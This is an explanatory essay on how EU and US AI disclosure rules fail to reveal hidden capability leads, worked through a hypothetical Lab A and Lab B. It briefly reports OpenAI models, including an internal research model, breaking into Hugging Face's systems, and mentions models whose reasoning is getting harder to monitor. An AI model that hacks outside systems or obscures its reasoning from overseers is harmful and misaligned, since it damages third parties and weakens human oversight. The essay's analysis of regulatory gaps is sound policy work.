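# Government disclosure requirements and hidden AI capabilities and methods

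## What a hidden AI lead is

A hidden AI lead is an advantage in AI capability that outsiders cannot infer from a company's released products, published research or known computing power. Leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, train models they do not sell and develop techniques they do not publish. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house. Does any law require a company to disclose such a lead to a government?

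Supporters of existing AI disclosure rules were mostly concerned with the technology's dangers, not with who is ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company favoured transparency because nobody could yet say what form the risks would take. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, which would help scientists and the public understand the risks better. A government learns who is ahead from such rules only as a by-product, if at all.

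### Compute, efficiency and internal use

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the many numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine does arithmetic. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between states, treats the first as a stock and the second as a flow. A machine that performs one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) every second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. Several laws set thresholds based on training compute.

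Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. That amount falls every year, but the rate is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the yearly efficiency gain at about fivefold on one set of assumptions, with a 95% interval from twofold to tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects a twofold to sixfold gain each year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. These estimates cover progress that outsiders can at least partly observe, and gains from techniques that a company keeps to itself are additional.

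Internal use means using a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or run AI research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the developing organisation, once it does real work there and is no longer being built. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively". They define it by task instead, and include any model that does AI research, generates training data, runs evaluations or maintains core infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. The broader definition is better for judging a lead, because a model sold to the public can also speed up its developer's research.

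In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and Pistillo (2025) expected that companies would first use their most advanced future systems internally. Outsiders can see little of this use. Kwon and Casper point out that when a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Internal use prompts none of this, and information gets out only when the company chooses to release it.

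### Four parts of a hidden lead

A hidden lead can consist of an unreleased model, an unpublished technique, tacit know-how, or faster AI research that internal models make possible. A company may have any of these without the others, and each gives it a different kind of power.

An unreleased model is one that a company has but does not offer to customers or the public. Anyone who ranks companies by their products will rank its owner too low. The owner can already use the model, often with fewer restrictions than a customer would face. Kwon and Casper note that companies frequently run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. Charnock and colleagues list the concentration of power inside companies and misuse by insiders among the concerns about such models. An unreleased model is at least a definite object, with a date, a size and a training run, so a law can require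 a company to report it.

An unpublished technique might be a better way to prepare data or to reward a model during training. It is valuable only when used in training runs, where it lets a company get more out of whatever compute it has. If two companies have equally good models today but only one has the technique, that company will build better models in future. But power based on a technique is less secure than power based on chips, because a departing employee can take a technique with them but not a data centre.

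Tacit know-how is skill that people have not written down or cannot write down. An experienced engineer may sense which wobbles in a training run to ignore and which should stop the run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its models in its own research, finds that people's remaining advantage over the models is roughly this sort of judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end. A rival who stole all the code would still lack this know-how, as would a regulator who had every company document. The movement of experienced staff between companies may therefore reveal more about who holds power than the companies' files do.

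A hidden lead in the speed of AI research is harder to measure because it is a rate. A company whose research runs one and a half times as fast as a rival's gains a year on it every two years, even if their models are equal at the start. Anthropic has published more about its research speed than most companies. In May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged. In the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that access to a model called Mythos Preview raised a person's output about fourfold. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 risk report described its AI research as significantly faster with AI, but not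 yet twice as fast.

Eight times, four times and less than twice can all be accurate, because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models why they differ. AI research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so the tasks that only people can do slow the rest, however fast the automated ones go. Progress therefore depends both on the share of tasks that AI can perform and on how much research work a unit of compute yields on those tasks. If both improve fast enough, progress keeps accelerating without new chips or staff. That happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty over whether it would. A government that wants to know whether a small lead will stay small therefore lacks the figure that would help it most, the rate of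 efficiency progress.

### Lab A and Lab B

Suppose two companies, Lab A and Lab B, have equal compute. Lab A has an unpublished technique that makes training four times as efficient. It has used 5×10^25 FLOP to train a model that Lab B would need 2×10^26 FLOP to match, and it uses the model only internally. Lab A's training run takes about 100 days on a cluster that sustains 5.8×10^18 operations a second, while Lab B would need about 400 days on the same cluster.

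Lab A has four fifths of the total when chips are measured by what they can produce in training, but an analyst who counts chips will give each company half. Lab B could also be using most of its compute to serve customers while Lab A uses its compute for research, which is why Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose how much of their internal computing goes to running internally deployed models.

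Is a fourfold advantage realistic? Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. The regression has the form

log-odds of score = constant + β × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

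Dividing a developer's effect by β and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The estimate of β is 0.79, so Lab A's factor of four adds about 0.48 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to about 62%. Real differences in the data are often far larger. Some developers were estimated to be up to 61 times as efficient as others. Among the major developers, the remainder alone, which compares models from the same company, differed by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

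The same study contains the best argument for using compute to judge who is ahead. At the frontier, 80–90% of performance came from scale, so a company's share of compute is a reasonable first guess. But that result covers the progress from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, over which training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. When two companies have equal compute, any gap between them comes from other factors.

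That part of the equation is least reliable for the companies that matter most here. The developer effect for OpenAI is roughly ten times the efficiency of small developers, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate. The compute figures for large closed models are outsiders' guesses. The sample includes only released models and excludes those that reason at length before answering, so Lab A's model could not appear in it.

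How long the advantage lasts is just as uncertain. If Lab A made no further progress and Lab B improved threefold each year, the low end of the range in *The Closing Window*, Lab B would catch up in about fifteen months. If Lab B improved sixtyfold each year, it would catch up in about four months. Lab A's fourfold advantage may also vary with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains that it could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute a developer has. One is the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and training data. A technique that gives Lab A little benefit in small models may therefore make a large difference in a large training run.

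### Six questions about a disclosure

A company can tell a government a lot about a model without revealing the company's lead. Six questions distinguish what a disclosure reveals from what it omits.

1. Does it show that the model exists? The other questions wait on this one. Kwon and Casper describe a circle in which regulators need information to establish that a company falls under their authority, and need the authority to obtain the information. An official who has never heard of Lab A's model has no reason to ask for its test results.

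2. Does it show how capable the model is? If Lab A reports a training run of 5×10^25 FLOP and nothing else, an official who goes by Lab B's record will place the model too low. Testing may not settle the matter either: Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" in August 2026 while conceding, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported, that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability.

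3. Does it show which method produced the model? Government testers might find that Lab A's model performs like one that cost 2×10^26 FLOP. They could not tell from its answers whether a new technique, unusually good data or a larger training run than Lab A admitted lay behind the result, and so could not say whether Lab A can do it again.

4. Does it arrive soon enough to matter? Anthropic estimates that the length of task that models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, a report on the best model of six months ago understates the best model of today by a factor of nearly three.

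5. Does it show how the model compares with rivals' models? A lead is a difference between companies, and a file on one company cannot reveal it. If Lab A reports the share of its code that AI writes and Lab B reports the hours that its researchers save, the official has two numbers and no comparison. Tadepalli observes that the leading developers do in fact each report different statistics on how much AI speeds up their research.

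6. Does it come with evidence that someone outside can check? METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found the company's staff survey weak support for its argument. People answer such surveys with poor calibration, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR could spot the miscount only because it saw more than the summary.

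### Who receives a disclosure

The answers also depend on who is asking. The public, which includes competitors, can read what companies publish but can't compel them to disclose anything. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company openly shifted much of its compute to internal use, its rivals might feel pressed to do the same. The researchers would give the public summaries and keep sensitive details for regulators and trusted outside experts. A regulator receives the documents the law requires and can punish a company for failing to provide them, but it mostly reads what the company has written about itself.

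A government tester works on the system directly. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have let staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) try to break non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. A tester may accurately assess what Lab A's model can do without learning how Lab A trained it.

Other governments are also a neglected audience. If Lab A sends a confidential report to officials in California, the European Commission, Britain and China learn nothing from it, and each may go on assuming that Lab A and Lab B are equally advanced.

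In Europe, the relevant rules are the EU's AI Act and the Code of Practice that spells out the Act's duties for general-purpose models, both supervised by the European Commission's AI Office. In the United States, they are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further. The European and state rules include duties to report serious incidents. Separately from these laws, security agencies and safety institutes such as AISI and CAISI run confidential tests. Kwon and Casper trace the weak spots in the European and American rules to an approach lawmakers borrowed from the regulation of ordinary products, where development ends before use begins and duties apply once a product reaches the market. That approach fits poorly with Lab A, which has no plans to put its model on the market.

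## Compute thresholds and the duty to report that a model exists

The simplest thing a company can disclose to a government is that it has trained a large model or is about to. A law that requires this needs a test for "large" that a company can apply before the model exists. The EU and California use training compute, as the US federal government did from 2023 to 2025.

### The EU's duty to notify

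The AI Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will.

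A company can usually tell early whether a model will cross the compute threshold, because it has to set chips aside before a large training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask developers to estimate the total training compute before the run starts and to notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. If Lab A makes its estimate on the day its 100-day run begins, its notice is due by day 14, nearly three months before the model is finished.

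The notice can be short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the company arrived at it. The guidelines offer two methods. The first works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip and U the average share of that speed the chips achieve. The second method, for the most common kind of large language model, is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Lab A would reach 5×10^25 FLOP with about 11,700 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed for 100 days. A model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens of training data gives the same total. A company may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30%, so Lab A's true figure could be anywhere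 from 3.5×10^25 to 6.5×10^25.

The Commission learns early from such a notice that Lab A's model exists or soon will, but it learns nothing about the technique, and Lab A's low figure could still mislead it about capability. An official who doubted a figure would have to use the Commission's separate powers to request information or evaluate the model. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

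A company reveals much more if it disputes the classification. It may argue that its model, despite exceeding the compute threshold, is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission strongly advises it to support this argument with details of the model's architecture, data processing, training techniques and expected benchmark scores. Only a company trying to show that its model is weaker has a reason to send these details, and one with a hidden lead can accept the classification and keep its methods out of the notice.

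### What counts towards the total

The guidelines' general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and for generating synthetic data that the public cannot obtain. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

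The exclusions matter more for a hidden lead. Developers need not count compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn. The guidelines give the example of exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. Suppose Lab A spent 3×10^25 FLOP on experiments before it found its technique. None of that goes into the total, although it is the company's best numerical evidence of the technique. The exclusion is reasonable as bookkeeping, since the experiments may benefit every later model and don't belong to any single one. But a company that invests heavily in efficiency then reports a smaller figure for each model and no figure for the investment.

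In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a parent model. Here too, the compute used to train the parent does not count towards the distilled model's total. Lab A could keep a powerful parent in-house and sell only the distilled version. If that version needed a notice, the notice would leave out most of the compute behind it.

Companies also improve models after the first large training run. The European Commission explains in its answers to questions about the Act that every version derived from the same large pre-training run counts as one model, whatever name the company sells it under. The Commission chose this rule because nobody has yet found a good boundary between a small change and a new model. Lab A could therefore notify once, spend a year improving the model with its secret technique, and owe no second notice under Article 52.

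### Models that a company keeps in-house

Lab A may not have to notify at all. The duty falls on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lab A could argue that it has no product and no plan for one.

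The Commission's guidelines count some internal uses of a model as "placing on the market". A use counts if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Lab A's model plausibly qualifies if it maintains the software behind a public chatbot, but the case is less clear if it only looks for better ways to train models.

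The European Commission's earlier set of answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), supports a still broader duty. It draws on Recital 97 of the Act's explanatory preamble, which deals with companies that build a model into their own system and then put that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the Commission limits it to models without systemic risk. Lab A's model is above 10^25 FLOP, so on this interpretation the company could not rely on the exception.

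Lab A's best defence is Article 2(6), which exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, found four ways the Act's provisions on scope would cover internal models, and gave particular attention to this exemption among the possible objections. Kwon and Casper consider the exemption narrow because research must be the sole purpose. A company whose engineers also use the model for everyday coding would have trouble meeting that requirement. A company that used the model only for AI research, which is the use most likely to extend its lead, would have a better case.

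The question became more pressing after July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that OpenAI's report gave the broadest confirmed role in the break-in to a research model used only internally, and warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they keep in-house. The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so a company that wants to stay silent has an argument for doing so until the Court rules.

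### California, New York and the lapsed federal duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much compute, even if it never finishes or sells the model. It becomes a large frontier developer, subject to the law's fullest duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

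The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that uses 7×10^25 operations on a first run and 4×10^25 on later training crosses the threshold, though neither stage would do so alone. California also appears stricter than the EU with companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose Lab A takes a freely available model that took 1.2×10^26 operations to train and improves it with 10^24 more. Under California's wording, Lab A's total includes both figures. Under the European Commission's working test, Lab A becomes the provider of the modified model only if its own training used more than a third of the original compute, and it used less than one hundredth.

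But SB 53 contains no equivalent of the EU notice. A company that crosses the threshold must publish safety documents and send the state summaries about internal use, but it has to work out for itself that it has crossed. Kwon and Casper point out that the state keeps no register of the developers the law covers. New York's RAISE Act does require developers to register, so officials at least know whom to ask. But Kwon and Casper also observe that the register identifies developers and not the systems they run internally, so if Lab A registered, New York would still not know about its model.

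President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies that were developing powerful models, or intended to, to report to the federal government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to describe current and planned training runs, the security around them, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. The interim threshold for reporting was 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on relevant activity from the past quarter and plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

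Executive Order 14110 had a second trigger, which required companies to report any computing cluster in one data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. Companies could not have avoided it by using a more efficient training method, which reduces the operations a model needs but not the number of chips in the building. Lab A would have escaped this trigger too, because its cluster peaks at about 1.2×10^19 operations a second, roughly an eighth of the limit.

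### What a better technique does to the count

Lab A's model takes 5×10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Lab B's equally capable model takes 2×10^26 FLOP, which is above both. Now suppose Lab A's technique is 25 times as efficient as Lab B's methods instead of four times.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
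|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B | 2×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Lab A, 4 times as efficient | 5×10^25 | Yes | No |
| Lab A, 25 times as efficient | 8×10^24 | No | No |

In the last case the run takes 16 days on the same cluster and brings no presumption of systemic risk in the EU. In general, the more compute a secret technique saves, the less likely the model is to cross a threshold and have to be disclosed. A model escapes a threshold once the company's efficiency advantage reaches the compute a rival would need divided by the threshold. For a model as capable as Lab B's, the required advantage is a factor of 2 in California and 20 in the EU.

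A company with such a technique would probably use all its chips to train a better model, not a smaller one. Suppose Lab A and Lab B each spent 2×10^26 FLOP on a model, but Lab A's training was 25 times as efficient. Lab B would need 5×10^27 FLOP to match Lab A's model. In Europe, assuming the duty applied, both companies would report the same figure to the Commission. The Commission would learn that both models exist, but it would have no sign that one was far ahead of the other. I expect this to be the more common failure, because ambitious companies seldom leave chips idle.

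A factor of 25 is a large gap between two companies at the frontier, but Mertens and colleagues found gaps of up to 61-fold between developers. Two years of ordinary progress would produce the same factor at the fivefold yearly rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measured capability on a single scale built from many benchmarks. Fivefold is that paper's central estimate in a range from twofold to tenfold, and the difference matters greatly for a fixed threshold. In three years, the compute needed to match a model that once took 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 1.3×10^24 at the twofold rate, 8×10^22 at the fivefold rate and 10^22 at the tenfold rate. The central figure is below even the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

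The EU's rule is meant to single out the most advanced models of the day, not every model as good as the leaders of 2023, so this decline does not in itself make the rule faulty. The problem arises when one company keeps its progress to itself, because progress that every company shares leaves their order unchanged.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones, counts toward a compute threshold if the law includes it, as California's explicitly does. The EU's guidelines count compute that directly adjusts a model's parameters or generates private training data. This should cover most reinforcement learning compute, but it leaves out training the separate reward models that score the attempts. If Lab A, which is 25 times as efficient, followed its 8×10^24 FLOP run with more than 2×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it would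 exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Neither law's training total includes the compute a model uses at run time. Many models now answer better if they reason for longer or make several attempts and select the best, so two models with the same training total can perform very differently depending on how much compute their owners allow for each answer. A company may use far more compute on an internal research problem than a customer would pay for. The EU's total includes that compute only if the company later trains a model on the private outputs.

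### The case for thresholds and the alternatives

The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but defends it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know their compute budget before training, whereas they can't measure benchmark scores until they have a model to test. A compute threshold is inexpensive to apply, and it spares small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless. Because scale accounts for most of the performance at the frontier, a threshold will catch most leading models even if compute is a poor basis for ranking them.

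The level of the threshold is also disputed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. A review of the threshold had been among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare officials many notices about ordinary models, but it would also release Lab A from the presumption at its original fourfold advantage. No single number can solve both problems, because more chips push ordinary models over any fixed threshold while better techniques allow exceptional ones to stay below it.

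One alternative is to classify models by what they can do. The European Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its listed criteria include capability evaluations, number of users and access to tools. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 also uses capability benchmarks. Designation would work well for Lab A, which is 25 times as efficient, if the Commission knew about its model. But the Commission is unlikely to hear of a model with no customers, and a company below the threshold doesn't have to send the notice that would prompt a test. Designation therefore works best for efficient models already on sale.

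Another option is to apply the threshold to the company. A law could require every developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, or controls more than a certain number of chips, to list its most capable models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Lab A's technique would not lower either figure, so the company would still have to report. SB 53 does this only in part, because its $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed 10^26 operations. Revenue is also a poor measure of a developer that sells little and uses its best models itself.

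A company-level threshold would still miss a small firm with an exceptional technique. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

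## What the EU's technical documentation says about methods

The AI Act requires companies to document their models, including how they trained them, and this duty covers methods more directly than any other law in force. The separate notice that a model has passed a compute threshold gives officials almost no information about training. But a company can describe a technique truthfully in its documentation without showing that it is new or how valuable it is, and some of the skill behind a successful training run may not be written down at all.

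### Article 53 and Annex XI

Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. It is uncertain whether these duties apply to a model the company never sells, just as it is uncertain whether the duty to notify does.

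The technical documentation covers how the company trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The company doesn't have to file it anywhere, but must have it ready in case the AI Office or a national authority asks. Officials may therefore not have read the documentation for any model on sale, even though they can request it.

Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty, unless the model carries systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, but not their training method. Suppose Lab A used its 25-fold version of the technique to train a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, and gave the model away. Unless the Commission designated the model as one with systemic risk, Lab A would owe officials no documentation of the technique.

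*Annex XI*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website about the Act, sets out the minimum contents of the technical documentation. A company must describe the model's design and training process in detail, including the techniques it used, its key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. It must also cover the origin, amount and selection of the data, and the compute, time and energy used in training. If the model carries systemic risk, the company must also describe its evaluation methods and results, its adversarial testing and its fine-tuning.

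A technique that cuts a model's compute to a quarter is surely a key design choice, so Lab A would have to document it. However, Annex XI does not require a company to measure what a design choice contributed or compare its methods with anyone else's. It also lets companies adjust the information to "the size and risk profile of the model". The Commission can amend the annex as the technology develops, so it could add a question about efficiency without a new law.

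### The Model Documentation Form

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns these requirements into a standard form, the *Model Documentation Form*. Independent experts drafted the Code, which is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The form is in the transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani. The other two chapters cover copyright, and safety and security. The form's entries on method are below. "Downstream companies" are those that build the model into their own products.

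| Entry | What the company writes | Recommended length | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A general description, such as "a transformer architecture" | 20 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies |
| Model design | Key specifications, with rationale and assumptions | 100 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Parameters | The total to two significant figures, or a range | None | AI Office (total); national authorities and downstream companies (range) |
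| Training process | Main stages, techniques, key design choices and what the model optimises for | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Decision rationale | How and why the company made its key choices in training | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data type and origin | Ticked boxes, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data | None | AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies |
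| Obtaining and selecting data | Methods used, including models that generated synthetic data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Scope of data | Subjects, regions, languages and so on | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data curation | Cleaning, filtering and augmentation | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies |
| Amount of data | Number of tokens or other units | None | AI Office (two significant figures); national authorities (one) |
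| Training time | Days and chip-days, or a range of months | None | AI Office (days); national authorities (range) |
| Training compute | FLOP, with the method of measurement | None | AI Office (two significant figures); national authorities (order of magnitude) |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, with the method of measurement | None | AI Office, national authorities |

If a company keeps to the recommended lengths, it will describe the model's design and training in 720 words and its main data methods in another 800. Annex XI requires a "detailed description", but most of these entries call for a general one. The Form's sample entry for the training process describes a model that first learns to predict the next word with a standard optimiser and then trains on human preferences, a description that would fit many language models. Oliver and Bommasani state that following the Code does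 not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so an official could still argue that 400 words are too few for an unusual technique.

Downstream companies receive their part of the Form without asking, and the model's developer normally has 14 days to answer if they need more. The AI Office must request its part, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary for the officials' tasks under the Act. Officials could not request information just to learn which company leads, but they would have a better case if they were deciding whether a model is among the most advanced and so carries systemic risk.

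National authorities might learn very little even with a good case. Expressed as an order of magnitude, Lab A's 5×10^25 FLOP becomes 10^25 if the lab drops the leading digit, but 10^26 if it rounds to the nearest power of ten. Lab B's 2×10^26 FLOP becomes 10^26 either way. Depending on how Lab A rounds, a national official could conclude that Lab B used ten times as much compute as Lab A or the same amount.

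The entry on data curation goes to downstream companies as well as regulators. Some of those companies may be competitors, and filtering can be one of a company's most valuable methods. The Act protects trade secrets here, but a company that writes one text for both audiences has a reason to keep it vague.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the AI Office's first requests for information, in August 2026, concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish website TIC's en la Web, reported that more than thirty companies received them, and that the questions on copyright and transparency went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks or published no training summary. Neither outlet mentions a question about training efficiency.

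### The Safety and Security Model Report

Companies that have signed the safety chapter must also provide the AI Office with a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. This report is more useful than the Form for judging a lead, and officials don't have to request it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, a company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may redact only what national security law requires. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

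In the report, the company has to justify its decision that the model's risks are acceptable, and much of the evidence concerns capability. The company includes every evaluation result relevant to those risks and explains how it ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's full abilities, and how the scores compare with human performance where that applies. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results themselves. It adds reports by outside evaluators if they exist and confidentiality permits. An official who read all this would know far more about what the model can do than one who knew only its training compute. But the tests deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, and two companies may choose different tests.

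Measure 7.1 requires a company to give a high-level description of a model's architecture, training method and data, and of how these differ from those of its other models on the market. Lab A would therefore have to explain what had changed since its last product, but not how its methods differ from Lab B's. The measure also covers the model's past and expected use, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Lab A would have to disclose that its model writes training code or designs experiments, but it would not have to estimate how much faster its research had become.

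Companies must also describe the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that they intend to use to develop the model further over the next six months. They must also describe how future models may differ in capability. The Code treats such plans as subject to change, but an official who compared one year's plans with the next year's models could learn which techniques a company had kept using.

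Measure 7.5 comes closest to requiring companies to disclose a hidden lead. Companies must report information that helps the AI Office understand whether the model materially changes the landscape of systemic risk. Examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, new architectures that materially improve on the state of the art in computational efficiency, and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Either the companies' Model Reports had not covered this, or officials wanted more than the reports contained.

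A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. It must then immediately send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and the information under Measure 7.5. Officials would therefore receive the most useful information about a new method before the full report. A company updates the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

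The timing of all this depends on the release date. If Lab A used its model in-house for nine months and then sold it, the report could arrive nine months into its lead over Lab B. On the range of efficiency estimates given earlier, Lab B might need only four to fifteen months to catch up. Officials would get one earlier hint from Lab A's safety framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risks. A signatory must settle this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model. The framework includes estimates of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its existing models has reached. If Lab A notified the Commission on day 14 of its 100-day training run, its framework would be due by about day 42.

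### The public summary of training content

The summary of training content is the only one of these documents that Article 53 requires companies to publish. In the AI Office's July 2025 template, companies report the broad size range of each type of data, the main public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most content, and the models that generated synthetic data. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so the Act calls for broad coverage rather than technical detail.

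Lab A's summary would place its 21 trillion tokens of text in the top size band, above 10 trillion. Many other companies' models would fall into the same band. A reader could learn where the text came from, but not how Lab A selected from it or ordered it for training.

Synthetic data could make the summary more revealing. If Lab A trained a product on the outputs of a stronger model that it had never released, a truthful answer to the template's question could be the first public sign that the stronger model existed. Officials could learn the same thing from the Form's entry on how the company obtained its data. The entry on "model dependencies" would not reveal the stronger model, because it covers only models already placed on the market.

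### Who has signed the Code

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must provide a Model Report but show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Companies that do not have or plan to develop a model with systemic risk do not have to sign the safety chapter.

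Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

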